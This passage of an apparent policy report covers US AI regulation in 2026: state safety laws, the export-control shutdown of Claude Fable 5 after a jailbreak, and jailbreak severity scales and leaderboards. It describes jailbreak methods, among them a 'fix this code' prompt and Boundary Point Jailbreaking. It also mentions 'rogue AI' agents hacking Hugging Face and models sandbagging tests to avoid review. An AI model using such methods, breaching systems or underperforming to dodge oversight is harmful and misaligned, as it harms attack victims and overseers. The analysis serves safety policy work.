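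When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's incident-reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta has since opened an investigation into the breach.

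*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules. It also recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. At present the law is poorly designed to produce that evidence, because companies generally do not have to report thefts or failed attacks that hurt nobody.

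### The federal attempt to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at replacing state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Some Republicans in Congress had already tried and failed to block state AI laws by legislation. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe several ways in which the order puts pressure on states:

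- The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws, due by 11 March 2026.
- States with such laws can lose some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, and agencies consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, while the Federal Trade Commission explains when its law on deceptive practices overrides state rules.
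- White House officials draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

The order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one with a federal law, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The task force could argue that states are unconstitutionally regulating business beyond their borders. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to this argument than the RAISE Act, which applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

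Despite this pressure, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The order may still deter states that depend heavily on federal grants, and a lawsuit could take years to resolve.

### One national rule or several state rules

The executive order argues for a single rule on the grounds that differing state laws create a patchwork that slows American companies in their competition with China. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "patchwork", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following the same core template.

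The differences between these three laws seem to add only a modest burden. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can write one framework to New York's level of detail, report every critical safety incident to all three states within 72 hours and hire one auditor. The argument for national regulation would be much stronger if ten more states adopted different definitions or required different tests. A national regulator could also share intelligence about foreign thieves that a state emergency office is unlikely to have.

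The main argument for state laws is that Congress may not act. Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its past deadlock on data protection and AI, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). States can also try different methods. Congress will have a reason to adopt Illinois's audits if they find serious failures that companies' own reports missed, and can leave them out if they produce only expensive paperwork.

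Some people who don't want strict regulation also support this approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

A good national law would be better than three state laws, especially if it required companies to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt. Overriding the state laws before writing the national one would remove the existing duties with no guarantee of a replacement. Illinois offers a way to avoid this, because it will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if those rules are at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting and independent audits.

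## The US order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that relied on voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any licensing of models.

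### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June is mainly about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and officials wanted to examine such models before attackers could use them. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains five provisions that matter most for AI security:

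- The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities.
- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They can also work with officials to choose those partners.
- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA form a clearinghouse with companies that want to take part. It coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps to distribute patches.
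- The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.
- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. For example, a developer could give the government a model on 1 March, give it to banks and power companies on 31 March, and release it to the public some weeks later. The partners could use those weeks to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

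The clearinghouse addresses the duplicate and false reports that better models create. If five companies scan the same widely used program, its maintainers might receive five reports of one flaw and hundreds of reports of flaws that don't exist. A clearinghouse can check each report once and send the maintainers the serious ones first. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. It also warns that federal systems holding so much sensitive information about models and vulnerabilities could attract hackers.

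The order deals mainly with the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. It does not mention jailbreaks or the origin of training data, and its benchmark measures a model's capabilities, not the strength of its safeguards. The dispute over Fable 5 was about safeguards, so the benchmark would not have settled it even if it had been ready.

Opinions differed on the licensing disclaimer. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the disclaimer ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but that the benchmark gave a future government much of what it would need to create one.

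### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safety classifiers that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

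The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

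The shutdown also hurt people who were using the models for defence. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security. Only a week before the US government made a company cut those allies off, President Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system the American military depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

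The government restored access in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

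In return, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so another developer in the same position would have little idea what the government might accept.

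### What the jailbreak produced

The Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

Requests like this are hard for a classifier to judge because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws. A programmer can use code that demonstrates a flaw to prove that the flaw is real and check that a patch works, but a criminal can use the same code as the starting point for an attack.

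Anthropic responded by blocking more than it considered dangerous. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers were meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak could therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything very dangerous. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique an example, because it produced only routine defensive work.

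The company's first statement, on 12 June, described the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities but did not mention the demonstration code. The 30 June account does mention it, so it is a better guide to what happened.

### How serious it was

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official told Politico, in an interview cited by the Atlantic Council, that the White House had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

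The best argument for acting quickly is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organisations. If a jailbreak had unlocked most of those abilities, waiting even a few days to investigate could have given criminals time to find many new ways to break into other people's computers.

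Anthropic denied that anything like this had happened. It tested whether other models could identify the vulnerabilities in the report, and many less capable ones could, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight other models it tried could reproduce the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use another model.

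However, a weaker model that can repeat a finding is not necessarily as capable as the model that made it. Suppose a program has 10,000 files and one serious flaw. A weak model might recognise the flaw when shown the right file. But if it searched the whole program and wrongly flagged 5% of the files, it would produce about 500 false alarms. A stronger model that wrongly flagged 0.1% would produce only about ten. The stronger model would be far more useful to an attacker, even though both can recognise the flaw.

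A fair comparison would give each model the same code, the same instructions and no hint about where to look. Anthropic does not say in its account how much code the weaker models had to search. Its result on the demonstration code is more convincing because every model presumably worked from the same known flaw.

The objection supports the view that Fable 5 may be much better at hacking than the weaker models, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak gave users those better abilities. Showing that would require using the technique to get help with a clearly harmful task, such as a working attack on a well-defended network. The government has not published an example of this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability that only Mythos-level models have, and that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

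On the public evidence, this was a narrow jailbreak and the government's response was out of proportion. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government may have had information it did not share. Even so, the government could reasonably have demanded a fix within days and suspended the model only if Anthropic failed to provide one.

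The order also implied a standard that no developer could meet. Before the release, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. They had found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic had warned that narrow ones were likely. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

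Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive for the order was a longer-running feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic sought limits on military uses of Claude. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a California court had ruled a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

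### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8.

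That figure covers one known technique, so it shows that Anthropic closed the hole Amazon found, but not how long a skilled attacker would need to find another. In CAISI's tests of agents, a model that withstood every public attack did much less well against attacks developed for it.

Repeated attempts make even the known technique more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts with similar wording would tend to fail together, and Anthropic could notice the pattern and close the account. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to detect such patterns, although some customers dislike the policy.

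The improved classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and users had already complained that the old safeguards were too broad. Anthropic has not said how often this happens. If programmers sent a million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of them, 5,000 more requests a day would go to the weaker model. Most of those users would lose only a little time, but the delay could matter much more to a hospital engineer trying to find a flaw before criminals do.

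A government that punishes missed jailbreaks but not false alarms gives developers a reason to keep widening their safety margins. A better test of safeguards would measure both, as China's chatbot test does by limiting how many harmless questions a model can refuse.

CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government's case because CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the shutdown, and its researchers praised the safeguards that were supposedly too weak.

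But this is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view, not a published evaluation. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models in July. A similar report on Fable 5 would have helped outsiders judge whether the shutdown was necessary.

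### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls what American companies send abroad. It acted against Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send these letters without proposing a rule or seeking public comment, and had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The president's order had disclaimed licensing, but ten days later BIS required a licence for two named models.

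Export law covers technology as well as physical goods, and its "deemed export" rule can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to Canada. The rule does not apply to sharing technology with American citizens or permanent residents. The Commerce letter covered both deemed exports to foreigners in the United States and ordinary exports to other countries.

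Whether the law can reach an AI model depends on what the foreigner receives. The table applies the distinctions that Rozenshtein draws.

| What a foreign national receives | Whether it looks like an export |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model weights, for example as an Anthropic engineer | Probably, because the weights are the technology itself |
| An answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool | Arguably, because the answer may contain controlled technical information |
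| An answer that summarises a contract | Probably not, because the user receives neither the model nor any controlled information |

Most customers type a request and receive an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless the access reveals the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

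The House of Representatives seems to have seen the same gap. In January 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

Commerce could reply that access to a model eventually gives away part of it through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work out much of the source code from it. If that possibility does not make access to object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a chatbot one either.

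Commerce could instead argue that the model's dangerous answers are the export. This fits the law better, but it would justify blocking only those answers, not barring foreigners from all use of the model. To defend the full ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak for a narrower rule to work, so the legal case would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

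In the letter, Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to people from every foreign country. It did not explain how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would serve military intelligence. Commerce also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, which is a more natural basis but still requires an export.

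Lawyers disagree about how weak the government's position was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal basis at least plausible. The Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called the basis "novel and uncertain".

A court nearly had to rule on whether the order was legal. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statutes. Legion asked the court to cancel the order.

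Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the government can use the same theory again. A future order that lasts only a few weeks could also end before a court reviews it.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

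OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had planned to release them to the public that day, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

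A delay of about 12 days could be useful. A bank could use the model to find and fix a flaw in its own login system before criminals got the same model. The benefit depends on whether the right organisations get early access and have time to act on what they find. A small company that supplies software to hundreds of hospitals may need early access more than a large bank with its own security team.

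No law required OpenAI to agree. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models after refusing a similar request, so its consent is poor evidence that the system was voluntary. OpenAI also had no published standard to meet during the 12 days. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it.

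The framework due under the president's order could have supplied that standard. The White House announced in early August that the framework was finished. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could have them. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information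 on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal still revealed something about the system. On 30 October, the government gave Protect Democracy a list of 30 records, 60 pages in all, that it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the main items:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
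- a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that named the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

The first of these messages dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, more than a month before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore approving who could use new models before they had written down how the system worked. The messages continued for at least six weeks after the framework was finished, so the approvals were not just a response to the events of June.

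The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the lists of partners come from confidential customer lists. Some of this secrecy makes sense. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, and hackers with a list of partners would know where to look for powerful unreleased models.

The same reasons do not apply to basic procedure. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long a review can last and how a developer can object, all without revealing any test questions. A seven-page document probably consists mostly of such procedural details.

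Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants it published. A start-up cannot prepare for a review if only its competitors have read the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework lets a developer share a model with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had to negotiate with the US government to regain access to new models.

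### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system, because it decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the other side of many political debates from the Center, reached much the same conclusion in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy", in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules.

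The argument against calling this licensing is mainly formal. The order disclaims licensing, developers do not have to apply for anything, and most models never reach the capability threshold. A separate article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

However, courts can stop a government action only if someone challenges it. Anthropic disagreed with the Commerce letter but obeyed it, OpenAI accepted the government's request, and the one customer that sued dropped its case once it regained access to the model. A developer has good reason not to sue if it expects to need the government's cooperation on its next release.

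For the most capable models, this works like licensing in the way that matters most to a company, because releasing a model against the government's wishes could mean losing it. It lacks the features that make ordinary licensing fair, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Two cases are not enough to show that every developer must now wait for approval, but the 28 messages suggest that the practice continued beyond two weeks in June.

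In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but still considered the order a significant escalation in government control of computing.

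The Atlantic Council proposes a more orderly process, in which CAISI would evaluate models and BIS could restrict one only after CAISI made a written finding. To suspend a product already in public use, the executive branch would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to committees in Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

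Under these rules, Congress would have seen the evidence on Fable 5 by 14 June, and Anthropic could have appealed against a specific finding instead of negotiating in private. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since the shutdown lasted only 19 days. Requiring ongoing harm is probably too strict. If testers found a universal jailbreak that gave anyone expert help with attacks on power grids, the government should be able to act before an attack happens. A serious and imminent risk, backed by written evidence, would be a better threshold.

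Any such system also has to protect the people who report problems. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can be used against them. Amazon's report led within days to the withdrawal of a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. A researcher who finds the next jailbreak may hesitate to report it unless governments and companies agree in advance which findings justify a shutdown and which need only a patch. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to address this problem with a common severity scale.

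## How companies rate and report jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In early July 2026, just after the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

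### How the scale works

The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

| Criterion | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Ordinary tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even expert hackers |
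| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much an attacker has to know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but produces attacks few experts could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

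If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

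The draft does not set a response for each level. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. For these, it said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock.

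The scale's lack of a deadline for each level is a serious gap. A company and a government could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-2 and still disagree about whether the company should fix it within a day, fix it within a month or withdraw the model. Deadlines would make the scale much more useful in a dispute like the one in June.

### Why the same jailbreak can change level

Assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have given attackers a large capability gain. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same result would be rated CJS-0.

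This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means a jailbreak's severity rating can fall because another company has released a dangerous model. If a competitor published the weights of a model that wrote working exploits, a jailbreak that made Fable 5 write the same exploits would be rated less severe, even though hospitals and banks would be no safer. DeepSeek's policy of comparing each new model with existing ones has a similar weakness.

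A fixed baseline avoids the problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons, which compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021. In time, though, almost every new model may exceed a fixed baseline. Developers could use a moving baseline to decide which jailbreaks are most urgent and a fixed one to track how much danger has built up.

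### Scoring the Fable 5 jailbreak

Enough is public about the Amazon jailbreak to try scoring it. It got Fable 5 to find software flaws that, according to Anthropic, weaker models could also find. Lyons (2026) reports in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* that the technique was just the prompt "fix this code", according to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the research paper. Moussouris did not think it counted as a jailbreak.

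Two fair judges could score these facts very differently.

| Criterion | A lenient judge | A strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models can do the same | Low, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program |
| Breadth | Not scored | Medium or high, because the same request could work on other code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, because the prompt is three words long |
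| Discoverability | Not scored | High, because programmers make such requests every day |

The lenient judge would rate the capability gain as zero and stop at CJS-0. The strict judge would rate it slightly above zero, add three substantial scores to that low one, and probably end up somewhere in the middle of the scale. They disagree only about the capability gain, which is also the hardest fact to establish.

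The score also depends on when it is assigned. On 12 June the researchers' report was still confidential, which would support a low score for discoverability. By 15 June, anyone could read the prompt in the news.

A rating at or near the lowest level seems right based on the public evidence, because nobody has shown that the technique can get a model to produce anything weaker models could not. But independent researchers should repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models.

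*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, rate its severity and match the government's response to the rating. Responses could range from a patch to cutting off public access.

CNAS has four criteria, which overlap with Anthropic's. Anthropic's draft lacks one of them, depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Depth is worth adding because a model is more dangerous if an attacker can steer it through every step of a break-in than if they can get only a single answer from it.

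### What the scale can learn from CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS has given software makers, security teams and regulators a common language for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS has been much less useful for deciding what to fix first.

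The main problem with a severity score is that it leaves out the flaw's circumstances. A flaw rated 9.8 may be in a program that no outsider can reach, while criminals may already be exploiting one rated 6.5 on a public website. Resilient Cyber cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS score alone reduced risk no better than picking them at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers such circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.

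The CJS criteria already cover some of this, since they include how easily an attacker can find and use a jailbreak, but they leave out what the jailbroken model can access. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls the shop's servers. A company that deploys a model would have to adjust the developer's rating for its own systems. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this step, as happened with CVSS.

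### Who uses it

No developer besides Anthropic appears to have publicly committed to rating its jailbreaks on the CJS scale, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped with the draft. On 10 November 2026, Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating. The rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria.

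Resilient Cyber points out that a scale will always raise doubts if it belongs to the companies whose models it rates. Its author would prefer an independent home such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that also covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in its success, but the founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST, which would make it easier to merge the two efforts.

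### What it costs to break a model

The CJS scale rates one jailbreak at a time. To compare whole models, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard on 29 July 2026 that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's researchers split known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a toolkit that automatically combined the parts into new attacks. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under identical conditions, asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks.

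FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It then estimated the cost of finding such an attack with the toolkit. For example, if each candidate attack cost $2 to test and one in 50 was universal, an attacker would spend $100 on average to find one. If the tests find no universal attack, researchers can give only a minimum cost.

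| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

Some of the successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The gap between the models matters because an attacker can switch between them, for example by trying Grok after Fable 5 refuses to help with a chemical weapon.

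The figures assume an unskilled attacker who relies on the toolkit. For some models, an expert who refined the attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even $14,000 is not much money for a criminal group, but anyone who sends a company thousands of suspicious requests risks losing their account.

Better methods could also lower the price. A plain refusal doesn't show an attacker how close an attempt came to working. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a way around this called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. As CNAS explains it, the attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then improves the attack text to keep the score high while removing the distortions, until readable prompts succeed. In April, the institute's testers found a universal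 jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

A universal jailbreak has also got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The article came out five days after the leaderboard, and Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive. The jailbreak does not contradict the ranking, which covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried.

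### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that every frontier model should be able to withstand. Version 1.0 covers popular jailbreak techniques and systematic combinations of them. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least some developers already defend against, so a company that falls short cannot argue that no defences exist.

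The standard is voluntary, but a government could require it when buying AI systems or use it to decide which models to test more closely. As with other fixed tests, developers could train models only to pass it, but FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, which should help it detect such models.

None of the four companies appears to have published a reply, and FAR.AI does not appear to have ranked newer models yet, though it plans to. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent results from a different test. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are success rates, not costs, so they do not show how much Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

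A third test covers a wider range of harms. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, introduced the "resilience gap", the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary prompts and its score under attack. A model that answered 90% of ordinary prompts safely but only 70% of jailbreak prompts would have a gap of 20 points. In the first version, the average gap across 39 text models was 19.81 points. The next version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), tested eight models with public weights across eleven kinds of hazard. It used only single-message jailbreaks, so it did not measure attacks that build up over a conversation.

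### How outsiders report a jailbreak

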